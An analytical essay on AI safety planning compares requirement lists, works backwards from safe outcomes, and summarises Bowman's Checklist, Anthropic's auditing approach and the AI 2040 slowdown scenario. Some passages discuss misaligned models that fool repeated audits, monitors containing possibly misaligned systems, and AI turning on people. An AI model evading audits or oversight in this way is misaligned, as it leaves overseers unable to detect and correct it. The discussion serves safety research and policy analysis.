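These scores depend heavily on the choice of items. The Report has a perfect score on the first five, while MacAskill and Moorhouse have a perfect score on the last three, where the Report has at most a mention. MacAskill and Moorhouse would score close to zero if the reference set were the survey's 13 technical challenges, because their paper isn't about how language models work. Their list covers more kinds of events, the survey and the Singapore text cover more technical problems, and neither kind of list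 is wider overall.

The label on a row also affects which lists appear to cover it. The survey's entry for "concentration of power" is a section on corporate power, mostly about lobbying, influence on public opinion and the funding of academic research. In the Singapore text, "market concentration" is one of nine topics that field tests might examine. In a foreword to the Report, India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists concentration of power among the Report's subjects, but the Report has no section on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term to mean coups and permanent dictatorships. If the row were called "AI-assisted coups", all three compendia would probably be marked "absent".

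The Singapore text also covers moral status only briefly, in one sentence of the paragraph on societal resilience. Song and colleagues write there that researchers should study how institutions and norms can adapt as AI systems come to act as autonomous entities, and potentially to be recognised as such.

### Group size

A large group might find more problems than a small team and still not publish more of them. Simple arithmetic with illustrative figures shows why.

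Suppose each person independently has a 3% chance of naming some neglected item. The chance that all 100 people in a group miss it is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the group finds it about 95% of the time. A team of five finds it with probability 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%.

Now suppose that each person also has a 2% chance of blocking the item once someone has named it. It gets past five people with probability 0.98⁵, about 90%, and past 100 people with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 13%. To reach the final text, it has to be both found and left unblocked:

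| Group size | Found | Unblocked | In the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.1% | 90.4% | 13% |
| 30 | 59.9% | 54.5% | 33% |
| 100 | 95.2% | 13.3% | 13% |

The team of five and the group of 100 are equally likely to list the item. The small team rarely thinks of it, while the large group nearly always thinks of it but usually drops it. With these figures, the best size is about 30.

The result depends heavily on each person's chance of blocking the item. If that chance were 0.1% instead of 2%, the item would reach the large group's final text about 86% of the time. Without vetoes, if 100 people can make suggestions but a single editor decides, and the editor has the same 2% chance of rejecting the item, it gets in about 93% of the time. The survey and the Report are closer to this arrangement than the Singapore text is. They still omit space resources, so either few of their contributors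 suggested the subject or the editors ruled it out of scope.

The calculation also assumes that people think independently, which exaggerates how much a large group finds. Suppose the 100 people are really ten sets of ten, and everyone in a set has the same ideas because they share the same training and reading. The group then has only ten independent chances to think of the item, and finds it 26% of the time. But there are also fewer independent vetoes, so the item, once proposed, escapes a veto about 82% of the time. It therefore reaches the final text in about 21% of cases, up from 13% in the original calculation. Like-mindedness can help a group when everyone has a veto, although it hurts badly when anyone can add items and nobody can remove them.

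Real groups are somewhere between these extremes. Most of the survey's 42 authors are academics, many of them in machine learning, while the Singapore contributors included regulators, company staff and campaigners. A group of machine-learning researchers would probably find more neglected problems by adding one historian of coups than by adding ten more machine-learning researchers.

Psychologists have studied a related question, whether people come up with more ideas together or apart. In 1958 Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block asked students at Yale to brainstorm, some in groups of four and others alone. They then pooled the ideas of the students who had worked alone, in sets of four, and removed the duplicates. The pooled lists had nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups' lists.

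In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced most of this loss to turn-taking. While one person talks, the others have to wait, and may forget or discard their ideas. In one experiment, people sat in separate rooms, and those who could speak only when a light showed that nobody else was speaking produced far fewer ideas than those who could speak whenever they liked. In 1993 Alan Dennis and Joseph Valacich removed the waiting by having people type ideas into shared software. Groups of 12 then did better than 12 people working alone.

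These short exercises mostly measured how many ideas people produced, rather than whether they found the few that matter. Still, they suggest that written comments, which all the compendia used, collect items better than meetings do. But the participants started from a blank page, while commenters on a compendium start from somebody else's draft. A hundred people correcting the same draft will probably notice fewer gaps than a hundred people who each write their own list first.

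### Problems that leaders don't recognise

A problem may be missing from a list because it is hard to understand, however many people contribute. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it. They are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system if they know such a problem is unsolved. They may well allow it if the unsolved problem is illegible, meaning that it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.

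Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems can do harm. Suppose a company will release a very powerful system as soon as it solves the problems its leaders recognise. Those problems will take four years to solve, and another that the leaders don't recognise will take five. If researchers help the company finish in two years, it will release the system three years before the unrecognised problem is solved, instead of one year before. By this reasoning, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because the leaders will then delay the release until it is solved.

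Dai remarks in passing that problems illegible to leaders are also more likely to be illegible to researchers and funders, and therefore neglected. If so, the same problems will tend to be missing from every list, and comparing the lists won't reveal them.

Several commenters rejected the premise that leaders wait for known problems to be solved before releasing AI systems. One pointed out that alignment is visibly unsolved and companies are carrying on anyway. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release systems regardless of known problems, solving those problems doesn't bring the release forward, so the argument that such work is harmful fails. This doesn't affect the remark about neglect, which doesn't depend on leaders waiting.

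Another commenter distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai answered that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form. The same commenter worried instead that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. A third reply was that legibility comes in degrees, so working on a half-understood problem may be a good way to help others understand it.

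The objection most relevant to coverage is that more legible problems may also tend to be more important. If obscure problems are mostly obscure because they don't matter much, a list is better without them, and Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. The commenter who raised this asked for concrete examples, and Dai responded with a second post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). Its entries include the possibility that power granted by AI will corrupt the people who hold it, and the concentration of resources in an economy run by AI. Dai also thinks the possibility that AI systems will be poor at philosophy is neglected.

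Some of these entries look important and others are hard to assess, so the examples don't settle the matter. The repository's 3% figure for AI welfare doesn't settle it either, because it shows that few authors list the subject but not whether the rest are right to leave it out.

Neglect of this kind may be worst in documents written for policymakers. The study of US federal documents provides some evidence for this, since none of the documents mentions AI welfare. According to the study, thinly covered risks tend to be the ones people consider conceptually or technically difficult to monitor and manage. But officials may also leave out a subject because it is outside their agency's powers.

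The International AI Safety Report is evidence that a list written for policymakers need not favor the subjects they find easiest to grasp. It dropped privacy, bias and copyright, which already have laws and regulators, and kept loss of control, about which experts disagree sharply. Because nominees from about 30 countries read the drafts, the report may have made loss of control more legible to governments, as Dai recommends.

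The survey is addressed mainly to researchers, but it covers the most unusual items no better than the Report does. Neither has an entry on the moral status of AI systems or on space resources. Anwar and colleagues wanted challenges that were ready for research and relatively undisputed, and a problem that few researchers understand is unlikely to qualify. The Report summarises existing research, so its writers have little to summarise when a problem has almost no literature. A problem can therefore be left out well before anyone considers how a minister would react to it.

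Dai's second post ends by suggesting that one could convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems they can't yet recognise, rather than explain each obscure problem separately. Anwar and colleagues similarly warn that their survey is missing important challenges, "both known and unknown". MacAskill and Moorhouse give "unknown unknowns" a separate heading. Even a very large group could probably agree on such a warning, because it doesn't name a particular problem that someone might object to.

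## Working backwards from a safe outcome to a list of requirements

A strategy team can draw up a requirement list by backchaining. The team chooses an end state, asks what must be true just before it, and repeats the question for each answer until it reaches something that a particular person or organisation could start now. It then gives each condition a date and an owner, and marks which other conditions it depends on. This process may lead the team to conditions that nobody had thought of as problems.

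### One chain from end to start

The requirements depend partly on which safe outcome a plan aims for. In an essay on how to solve the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two outcomes he would accept. In "victory", people avoid losing control of AI and gain the main benefits of superintelligence. In "costly non-failure", they avoid losing control but give up some of those benefits. A plan for victory requires a way to align a superintelligence, which a plan for costly non-failure may never need.

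One chain leading back from victory, much simplified, looks like this:

1. People have the main benefits of superintelligence and are still in control.
2. Just before that, developers have a reliable method for aligning a superintelligent system.
3. Before that, AI systems about as good as human researchers do most of the work of finding the method.
4. Before that, careful developers are the only ones with such systems. A rival with a stolen copy could skip the alignment research and race ahead.
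5. Before that, the developers' data centres can withstand a determined attack by the most capable states.
6. Before that, somebody builds an isolated data centre, and outsiders try to break into it.
7. Before that, a developer's head of security writes a design and gets a budget for it.

The chain can stop at step 7 because a head of security could start on the design this week. Working backwards through the steps again, with a duration for each, gives the dates. Suppose the developer expects the kind of AI systems described in step 3 to arrive in January 2030 (all figures here are invented).

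| Condition | Depends on | Owner | Time needed | Must start by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders have tried to break in and failed | A finished data centre | An independent security firm | 6 months | July 2029 |
| The isolated data centre is finished | An approved design | The developer's head of operations | 18 months | January 2028 |
| The design has approval and a budget | Nothing further | The developer's head of security | 6 months | July 2027 |

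If the AI systems arrive a year sooner than expected, the design work should have started in July 2026, so a team drawing up this table in December 2026 is already five months late. Without dates, the list would look equally achievable on either timeline.

The chain also contains choices. At step 3, human-level AI systems are only one way to get the alignment research done. Carlsmith gives several others, including better human researchers (through biological enhancement, or by running detailed copies of human brains on computers) and a global pause that gives existing researchers more time. He understands the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to favour a pause followed by enhanced humans. Someone on that path might never need steps 3 to 7. Carlsmith calls intermediate goals like these "waystations", and points out that someone who reaches one must still decide what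 to do next.

Most steps also have more than one prerequisite. If every condition had three, working back six steps from the end state would produce 3⁶, or 729, starting points. Many would coincide, but a team still has to choose which branches to follow, and it can easily drop an important one.

Carlsmith's model of AI safety helps spot dropped branches. Each developer has a capability frontier (the most powerful AI it has built) and a safety range (the most powerful AI it could build safely), and the aim is to keep the frontier within the safety range. Safety progress widens the safety range, risk evaluation shows where its edge is, and capability restraint stops developers from crossing it. The chain above consists almost entirely of safety progress and security. It doesn't stop a second developer from recklessly building its own superintelligence without stealing anything, so all seven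 steps could succeed and still not lead to victory.

### The Checklist

One of the fullest lists of this kind is *The Checklist* (September 2024) by Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic. It covers what Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, would need to accomplish for the development of broadly superhuman AI to go well. The list draws on discussions across the company, but none of it is a company commitment. Bowman presents it as a personal best guess and expects most people at Anthropic to disagree with at least a few major points.

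The list rests on seven assumptions, which Bowman considers plausible enough to plan around but not certain. He uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research. His central assumption is that such AI is possible and will probably arrive this decade, in a world not wildly different from that of 2024. He also assumes that it could speed up AI research enough to produce substantially superhuman systems within months or years, and that alignment takes real effort and gets harder as systems become more powerful.

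*The Checklist* divides the goals into three phases, which it calls chapters. It uses the scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to dangers. Models at higher levels need stronger protection.

| Phase | Best models | Goals listed | What the phase has to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preparation | Not yet transformative; ASL-2 to early ASL-4 | 19 | Make the first transformative systems safe enough to use |
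| 2. Making the AI systems do our homework | Roughly human-level; ASL-4 | 6 | Use those systems to solve alignment for superhuman ones |
| 3. Life after transformative AI | Broadly superhuman; ASL-5 | 0 | Help put the big decisions in suitable hands |

Bowman thinks developers can tolerate some misalignment in Phase 1, because they won't trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions and will probably catch bad behaviour before it becomes a global catastrophe. As a second layer of protection, he wants monitoring and other safeguards strong enough to prevent serious harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. Other goals include securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), working to understand its internals, and preparing to halt development or withdraw a model from use.

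Much of the phase involves proving safety to other people. For ASL-4 models, Bowman expects developers to write safety cases, reports giving evidence that a system is safe in stated circumstances. He also proposes testing the scaling policy by considering what would happen if another company adopted it under a leader who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense. A good policy would still make that company behave safely, or at least make its failure to do so very visible.

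The standard is much higher in phase 2. By the end of that phase, developers must have "fully, perfectly solved" the core of alignment, or an almost equally hard substitute such as corrigibility (a system reliably accepting correction). They must also be able to protect the weights from top-priority attacks by the most advanced states. Bowman sets no goals for phase 3 because he hopes the company will have few major decisions left by then. If it still has some, its main aim should be to pass them to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well.

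That handover is the closest thing *The Checklist* has to an end state. Bowman doesn't derive every goal from it step by step, and takes the list more seriously than the division into phases. But he clearly arrived at parts of the list by working backwards. A developer needs strong tests for ASL-5 dangers by the time it has an ASL-4 model, and for ASL-4 dangers by the time it has an ASL-3 model. Since good tests take many attempts, it should try early versions long before they seem relevant.

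*The Checklist* has almost no calendar dates. Its deadlines are capability levels, so unlike the deadlines in the table above, they move automatically when AI progress speeds up. But they don't show how many months are left, so Bowman includes better forecasting of dangerous capabilities among the goals.

Anthropic as a company is responsible for most of the goals, and particular teams or its board are responsible for a few. Bowman's most urgent example of something outside the company's power is a set of respected independent organisations that could judge safety cases. Anthropic can't create its own judges without a conflict of interest, so an essential part of its approach depends on others outside the company.

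The first goal in phase 1 is "not missing the boat on capabilities". Bowman writes that staying close to the frontier is perhaps the top priority, subject to possibly very demanding safety constraints, because a company without advanced models has little chance to do this safety work. The goal is on the list because the plan is for a developer that is run by safety-minded people and keeps up with its competitors. An academic would find it useless as general advice, and someone trying to slow AI development would find it harmful.

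### Objections to The Checklist

Several critics thought *The Checklist* left out the hardest part. One compared its three phases to the business plan of the underpants gnomes in *South Park*, who collect underpants in phase 1, expect a profit in phase 3, and have only a question mark for phase 2. In this critic's view, Bowman assumes that careful, competent work will be enough, but the problem may be of a kind that such work doesn't solve. The critic still thought a developer who carried out the list would be far better off than one who didn't.

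A commenter found the gnome comparison unserious because researchers had already published early demonstrations of AI systems doing alignment research. One system had discovered new training methods for language models, and another had run interpretability experiments. Someone else replied that these results wouldn't persuade a sceptic, who doubts that the same approach can work for a superintelligence, not that early systems can do useful research.

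A second critic asked for concrete research bets that somebody is already defining and testing, and expected most such bets to fail. The goal of perfectly solving alignment comes with none. Bowman argues for waiting because researchers in phase 2 will have models much closer to the ones they need to align, and human-level AI systems to help. This is a reasonable argument for postponing part of the work, but it adds two requirements. Those systems have to be trustworthy, and people have to be able to judge the research they produce. Phase 1 includes goals aimed at the first requirement. On the second, Bowman mainly says that people must stay well enough informed to be confident in their assessment.

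The same critic wanted a clear exit plan, with an argument that the final state is acceptable, and proposed an alternative plan. Developers would stop at AI systems good enough to replace the best human experts and trustworthy enough to defer to on questions that people can't check. The United States and its allies would then prevent anyone from building much smarter systems for at least several years. The critic put the risk from even these human-level systems at about 25% if developers made only a token effort at safety, but thought a substantial effort could lower it.

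Choosing a different end state changes the list of requirements. Under the critic's plan, aligning a substantially superhuman AI is no longer urgent, and an enforceable international limit becomes essential, along with cheaper ways to track data centres and verify agreements. The plan avoids the requirement that looked least achievable in *The Checklist*, but another commenter doubted that the US government could enforce such a limit and didn't see why that would change within five years.

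Bowman and the critic also disagreed about when AI systems would need protection against top-priority state attacks. Bowman expects the first transformative systems to need protection against all but the most sophisticated state attacks, and lists the stronger protection as a later goal. The critic would want it as soon as AI makes researchers more than five times as productive at improving AI software, and expected that to happen by the time transformative AI arrives. Both lists include this protection, so comparing only what they include would miss the disagreement about timing, even though a state could steal the weights in the meantime.

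*The Checklist* defines alignment narrowly, as developers being able to steer their systems with confidence. In another objection, a commenter asked why anybody should expect developers, or governments that can coerce them, to steer in a good direction. Power may corrupt them, a persuasive AI may mislead them, or they may make philosophical mistakes about what a good direction is. The commenter saw no plan for gaining the wisdom that such a new situation would require. Bowman leaves the question of what counts as harmless to an "outside consensus", and the largest decisions to legitimate institutions, some of which may not exist yet.

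A company has good reasons not to settle moral questions for everyone. But if its plan relies on wise institutions, the plan can only succeed if they exist, so backchaining should continue by asking what such an institution would need to know, who would set it up, and by when. A second commenter suggested a modest fix. *The Checklist* has a place for a future argument that AI will follow instructions, though nobody can write it yet. It could also have a place for a future argument that following those instructions will lead to good results.

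The closest Bowman came to a reply was Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*, named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. It argues that because researchers probably won't understand alignment deeply before the first human-level systems arrive, developers should concentrate on catching and fixing misalignment. They would train a model and audit it with many largely independent methods. If they saw a warning sign, they would look for its cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release. If the same failures kept coming back, they would change plans and explain as best they can why alignment seems so hard.

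One weakness, which Bowman discusses, is that repeated attempts may select for a model that can fool the audits. How bad this is depends on how many good audits there are and how common misalignment is to begin with. For example, if each audit independently catches 70% of misaligned models and aligned models always pass, two audits miss 9% of misaligned models, while six miss about 0.07%.

| Share of training attempts that produce a misaligned model | Chance that the model which finally passes is misaligned, two audits | The same, six audits |
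|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 0.07% |
| 99% | 90% | 7% |

Real audits wouldn't be independent, particularly against a model that is trying to evade them all, so the figures for six audits are optimistic.

This fills in some of the missing middle by describing how a developer might get AI systems it can trust to do research, and what to do when an attempt fails. But it covers only roughly human-level systems. Anthropic expects both key assumptions, that the loop will finish and that a model which passes is aligned, to start failing once systems are substantially better than people at reasoning. The hope is again that earlier AI systems will have sped up safety research by then. The essay doesn't address who should decide what AI is for.

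### What would make it a complete plan

BlueDot Impact offers four basic criteria for judging a plan. They apply to *The Checklist* as follows.

| Criterion | What it asks | *The Checklist* |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | If people carry out every action, will the world be in a good state? | Only if other institutions make good decisions in phase 3 |
| Action-oriented | Does it consist of actions, with owners and timelines? | Partly; most items are goals, and most belong to one company |
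| Feasible | Could it plausibly happen, without major actors having to work against their own interests? | Mostly, though a long pause could threaten the company's survival |
| Encompassing | Does it cover every actor and the whole period until the world is safe? | No; it covers one developer and lists nothing for phase 3 |

Five further criteria are desirable but not essential: a plan should be clear, robust when parts of it fail, informed by evidence, specific, and positive about the future it leads to. On specificity, BlueDot Impact makes the unusual suggestion that a plan should probably exclude some of the people now working in AI safety. A document in which everyone in the field can find their current project probably doesn't rule much out.

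Not all of this criticism is fair to Bowman, who describes the list as the topics that more detailed plans will have to cover. In BlueDot Impact's terms, the list is a set of goals on the way to a plan.

The feasibility criterion can conflict with backchaining, because working backwards shows what must happen whether or not anybody wants to do it. If the chain ends at "the leading company gives up its lead", a team can drop the plan as infeasible or ask what would have to be true for the company to agree. Perhaps its rivals would have to stop as well, and the company would need a way to check that they had. Asking this produces more requirements, but they are closer to things people might do.

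### Asking what people need to know

Another variant of backchaining produces questions instead of tasks. In *What would adults in the room know about AI risk*, Rose Hadshar of Forethought imagines that sane and competent adults are in charge of the transition to advanced AI. They are "adults" as a child imagines them, calm and sensible even in an unprecedented situation. What would they make sure to find out? Hadshar's first answers are:

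- what pressures will favour some kinds of AI systems, and some kinds of people, over others
- how other people are likely to act, for example whether the US government will panic or China will carry out its threats
- which actions are hard to reverse
- when to take a leap of faith, such as slowing down in the hope that others will follow
- which questions people can safely leave to AI systems, and which they have to answer themselves

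This approach is better than *The Checklist* at revealing that a task is unnecessary. If it turned out that no state was likely to steal a model's weights before 2035, the isolated data centre in the example above could wait. The approach is worse at getting anything done, since someone still has to act on the answers. Hadshar acknowledges this. She says that what the adults would actually do is another very important question, which she hasn't thought about as much.

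Readers who tried the exercise reached different conclusions. One thought that adults would expect most of their plans to fail and prepare a dozen layers of backups. Another thought that adults wouldn't build something that could replace the human race until they were as sure as they could be of doing it right. This reader added that the world had already failed that test because several groups were racing ahead, and that the harder question was how adults should behave in a race they wouldn't have started.

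### Questions that can wait

The exercise grew out of a session that Lizka Vaintrob ran at a retreat. Vaintrob, Hadshar and Owen Cotton-Barratt developed it into a longer argument, *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), in which "punt" means "put off". They argue that strategy researchers should work first on decisions that people will face early in the transition, even if later decisions matter more.

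There are more open questions than today's few researchers can handle. At some point, AI will greatly increase how much strategic research people can do, and an extra month of human work on most questions will then add very little. Work done now keeps its value if it improves a decision people have to make before that point, or if it brings the AI help sooner or makes it work better.

They define the early period as ending a month or two after the capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level. Their rough guess is that this will happen in five years, with a range of perhaps 1.5 to 15. By default, they would assume that questions about later periods can wait, unless there is an active reason to make an exception. The table gives some of their examples.

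| Subject | Can probably wait | Probably can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for managing weaker AI, as a step towards later ones |
| Coups | Direct defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Defences against coups that could happen sooner |
| AI welfare | How exactly companies should respond to different things that AI systems report about themselves | Which decisions about AI welfare might be hard to undo, and when they will come up |
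| Space | How to divide up galaxies | Perhaps some basic concepts and coalitions |

They would still do a small amount of work on questions that seem safe to postpone, in case that judgement is wrong. One reader wrote that the essay had revealed major mistakes in their own priorities.

The essay partly conflicts with other work from the same organisation. On its view, space resources and digital minds, two of the subjects that set MacAskill and Moorhouse's list apart from the compendia, would be much lower priorities for researchers. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* describes earlier work arguing that people can't always delegate such challenges to future AI systems. Both positions allow for exceptions, so the dispute is mostly about where to put the burden of proof. Vaintrob, Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt expect decisions about space to come later, but even they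 would have a reason to work on the subject now if a country could establish a lasting claim there before much AI advice is available.

They also doubt that backchaining is reliable over such long periods. Thinking about the very late stages could in principle show what position people should aim to be in at the end of the early period, but it requires reasoning about a world very different from the present one, through several eras that each have a vast range of options. They recommend looking ahead only as far as a "foresight horizon", somewhere before the global economy has grown a hundredfold, and asking what would leave people well placed at that point. They would also work forwards, by asking what people can influence today and whether they should influence it.

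Longer chains are less likely to be sound. If a team has an 80% chance of getting each link right, a chain of three links is sound about 51% of the time (0.8³), and a chain of six about 26% (0.8⁶). The later links are probably less reliable, so the true figure for a long chain is likely lower. A backchainer could answer that some early conditions appear in nearly every chain. Model security, for example, is useful whether the end state is victory or a long halt, so a mistake about the distant future might not remove it from the list.

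A reader raised a different limit, which is that some preparations have unavoidable delays, such as monitoring and defences against biological threats. The argument applies to research on strategy because that research is almost entirely thinking, which AI can multiply quickly. The data centre in the example above would also be delayed, because it would take many months to build even if AI perfected the design in an afternoon.

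### How much early work on late questions is worth

The philosopher Toby Ord made the most precise objection. He accepted the basic argument but thought uncertainty weakens it considerably. For example, there might be a 50% chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on some late-stage question as people could do now, and a 50% chance that it will do almost none. AI might fail to help because the company with the best systems doesn't use them for this, because the kind of thinking required improves more slowly than other abilities, or because people need the answer sooner than expected.

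Ord assumes that each extra hour of research is worth less in proportion to the work already done, so in the first case an hour of work today keeps less than 1% of its value. In the second case it keeps all of it. The expected value is then about

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 100% ≈ 50%

of what it would be if AI were certain not to help. A 50% chance that AI takes over the question only halves the value of working on it now. A 90% chance cuts it roughly tenfold, to about 11% on the same calculation.

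A factor of two often isn't enough to change a person's choice of topic, because a researcher's best project in one category can easily be more than twice as good as their best in another. Someone with an excellent idea about space law should perhaps pursue it. Ord concludes that timing should be an important consideration in choosing what to work on, but not a filter.

For the field as a whole, the same assumption about diminishing returns implies that, among equally important questions, one with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should get half as much work as one that AI will certainly not take over, and one with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. With one question of each kind, the shares of effort are about 62%, 31% and 6%. Vaintrob, Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt had already allowed for some work on late-stage questions as a hedge, but Ord's figures suggest considerably more. If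 a late-stage question is ten times as important as an early one, the two should get equal shares even if the late-stage question has a 90% chance of becoming redundant. Ord notes that the calculation treats AI help as either overwhelming or absent, and isn't sure how best to relax that assumption.

Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but disagreed about two of the inputs. One was the probability that plenty of AI analysis will arrive before an issue becomes critical. Ord found it hard to put this above 90%, partly because outsiders may not have access to the best tools and people need time to get used to new ideas. Cotton-Barratt thought higher confidence was often justified, because very rapid progress would make some things easy long before anybody needed them. He suggested that someone living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that people would have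 far more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the moon. If the probability is 99%, the value of working now falls about fiftyfold.

The other input was how much researchers can influence futures where AI doesn't help in time, since early work on a late-stage question matters mainly in those futures. Cotton-Barratt expects them to go significantly worse, but that doesn't show whether effort achieves more or less in them. If it achieved three times as much, a 90% chance of AI help would reduce the value of early work to about a third, not a tenth. If it achieved very little, the case for waiting would be stronger than Ord's figures imply. It may also be better to put the effort into making timely AI help more likely. Cotton-Barratt was unsure which futures people can influence more, and thought this question more relevant than the size of the discount.

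Ord agreed that conditioning on those futures is technically right, and found it fairly easy to do within a single project. A researcher who has chosen a late-stage topic can work as though no advanced AI advice will arrive in time. Ord found it harder to do when choosing between topics.

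## When a requirement is necessary, and for which plan

Ord and Cotton-Barratt disagreed about how much a piece of work is worth, which is a separate question from whether success depends on it. Even if a condition is essential to a plan, spending money on it may be a poor choice, for example because the condition will almost certainly hold anyway.

### Necessary, sufficient and important

Three words need exact meanings here:

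- A condition is *necessary* for an outcome if the outcome can't happen without it.
- It is *sufficient* if the outcome is certain once the condition holds.
- Its *importance* is the chance of the outcome if the condition holds, minus the chance if it doesn't.

Hardly anything is strictly necessary for a safe AI transition. Even a method for aligning superintelligence isn't, since people might never build superintelligence. Most items on requirement lists are necessary only for a particular plan, which fails without them, although some other plan could succeed.

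The tree below has two plans, which share one condition.

```
Safe outcome
├── Plan 1: slow AI development down
│   ├── R1: countries can check each other's data centres (0.5)
│   └── R2: regulators judge correctly which AI is safe   (0.4)
└── Plan 2: halt AI development
    ├── R1: countries can check each other's data centres (0.5)
    └── R3: the halt lasts for decades                    (0.3)
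```

The numbers are invented probabilities that each condition will hold, and the conditions are assumed to be independent. If people succeed when either plan works, success requires R1 and at least one of R2 and R3, so the chance of success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.29.

| Condition made 0.1 more likely | New chance of success | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.348 | 0.058 |
| R2 | 0.325 | 0.035 |
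| R3 | 0.320 | 0.030 |

Only R1 is necessary under every plan. R2 is necessary under Plan 1, and R3 is necessary under Plan 2. R1 and R2 are sufficient together, but no requirement is sufficient alone.

R1 is also the most important condition with these figures, but a necessary condition isn't always the most important one. If R1 already had a 90% chance of holding, raising R2's chance by 0.1 would add 0.063 to the chance of success, slightly more than the 0.058 from raising R1's by the same amount. R2 also comes first under the original figures if people have to commit to Plan 1 in advance. Their chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and an extra 0.1 adds 0.05 through R2, 0.04 through R1 and nothing through R3. So a committed supporter of Plan 1 can reasonably put off work on R1, which somebody unsure about the plans would fund first.

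### The race behind Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed version of the slower path. The AI Futures Project had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the project, explains the new scenario in a July 2026 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He sees about a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. After that, AI systems could improve their successors faster and faster, which researchers call an intelligence explosion.

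Kokotajlo's team thinks a race through that period creates five main problems. From most to least worrying, they are:

- **Loss of control.** Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions.
- **Concentration of power.** Between one and three companies could take over most jobs while choosing their AI systems' values in private.
- **War between great powers.** The balance of power could swing sharply towards whichever country gets superintelligence first.
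- **Loss of jobs.** Governments have less reason to care about citizens whose work they no longer need.
- **Misuse by terrorists, criminals and small states.** Kokotajlo expects well-funded defenders to handle most of this, but biological weapons may be easier to make than to stop.

In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 US election, and the winner has five options.

| Option | What the United States does |
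|---|---|
| Plan D | Lets its companies race as fast as they can |
| Plan C | Regulates them, but slows them by no more than a few months so that China can't overtake |
| Plan B | Does the same, and also tries to hold back Chinese AI, perhaps by sabotage |
| Plan A | Agrees with China to slow down, with each side checking the other |
| Plan S | Shuts down AI development under an international agreement |

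In the team's short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, negotiations with China fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. The team therefore treats two-way verification as necessary for any deal, including Plan S.

### How the slowdown works

The United States and China begin by finding the world's AI chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains on Astral Codex Ten that this may be feasible because only a few companies design or manufacture the chips, most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records can help trace the rest. The team estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5% of the chips, and calculates that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the missing 1.5%.

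AI development stops completely for about six months in 2029 while both countries install monitoring equipment. Existing data centres keep serving customers with hardly any interruption, because inspectors quickly fit them with devices that prevent large training runs. Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that the equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The two countries could start without it by sending people to confirm that the chips are switched off, but they would lose all the revenue those chips could have generated in the meantime.

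Four principles govern what happens next:

1. **Buy time.** Governments prohibit rapid intelligence explosions but let AI improve more gradually.
2. **Make research transparent.** Companies publish how they train frontier models and what happens in their research data centres. Conversations with customers stay private, and so do model weights.
3. **Spread AI widely.** Several companies in several countries reach the frontier. Kokotajlo expects this to follow from the first two principles, since a company can't build a large lead if it has to move slowly and publish its methods.
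4. **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the two sides destroy the data centres built since it began. The United States builds its new ones in Mongolia and China builds in Canada, so that each side can reach the other's without invading its territory. Each side can also shut down the other's chips remotely.

There is no world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and other countries can see what it permits and pressure it to change its policy.

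In the scenario, everyone pauses AI development in the mid-2030s at systems about as capable as top human experts. The economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, so the US government pays a dividend to every citizen. Huge numbers of AI systems work on alignment under close guard. The pause can continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved, but it ends around 2040, when people trust AI enough to give it the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Elected leaders and other officials still make ordinary policy.

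| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The US and China make a deal | The US accepts inspection, and China prefers a tie to losing the race |
| They find the chips | Few companies make them, and large data centres are hard to hide |
| They monitor the data centres | Nobody can secretly disable the monitoring |
| They slow down software research | Regulators recognise dangerous research and stop it |
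| They pause at expert-level AI | Guards and monitors can contain systems that may be misaligned |
| AI systems solve alignment | The systems do honest research, and people can tell |
| Each side can reverse the build-up | Each is willing to destroy the other's data centres and lose its own |
| People hand over some decisions | They have very strong evidence that the AI is aligned |

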